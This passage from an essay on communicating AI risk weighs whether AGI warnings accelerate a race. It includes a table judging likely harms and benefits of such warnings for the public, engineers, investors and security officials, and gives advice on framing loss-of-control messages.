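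Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, thinks warnings have already made the US government covet AI. By his account, Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones operating without human control, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was aggressive perhaps partly because of hype that warnings had made worse. This is a guess about one man's motives, and military leaders wanted better weapons and surveillance long before anyone warned about AGI. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* raises the broader worry that fear of AI among powerful people could itself threaten peace and stability.

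The ratings below are judgements, because no study has compared the effects of warnings on these four groups. Harm means speeding up a dangerous race, and benefit means making a catastrophe less likely.

| Audience | Likely harm (judgement) | Likely benefit (judgement) | Strength of evidence | What the message should include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Low per person, since few can join the race and most already expect AI to disrupt work | Moderate if concern turns into pressure on legislators | Moderate on beliefs, weak on lasting action | How makers could lose control, how uncertain the timing is, and a specific request |
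| Engineers | Moderate, since a few may join or found AI companies | High if they do safety work that would not otherwise happen, or refuse dangerous work | Weak: founders' histories and personal accounts | Unsolved problems in controlling AI, and the chance that safety work will also speed up products |
| Investors | Low for those already committed to AI, high for a wealthy newcomer | Low to moderate, mainly if they demand safeguards or withhold money | Weak: market data cannot isolate the effect of warnings | Known failures, legal and safety costs, and no untested company claims |
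| Security officials | Potentially very high, since one could help start a national programme | Potentially very high, since one could help win limits or an agreement | Very weak: anecdotes and public remarks | Why winning would not ensure control, and how rivals could verify a slowdown |

Karnofsky suggested telling engineers about particular lines of alignment research, including why each might fail and what makes it interesting. That gives a talented listener something to do other than build the most powerful system. MIRI also wants to argue with technical people because they are best able to find its mistakes.

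A private briefing can follow the advice for one audience, but a book or viral video reaches all four audiences at once. Its creator should plan for the most dangerous person likely to see it, such as a future founder or minister. That means explaining early why whoever builds the AI might lose control of it, and leaving out rousing claims about how much power the first builder would gain. The story that Engagious tested, which leads with harm, comes close to this.
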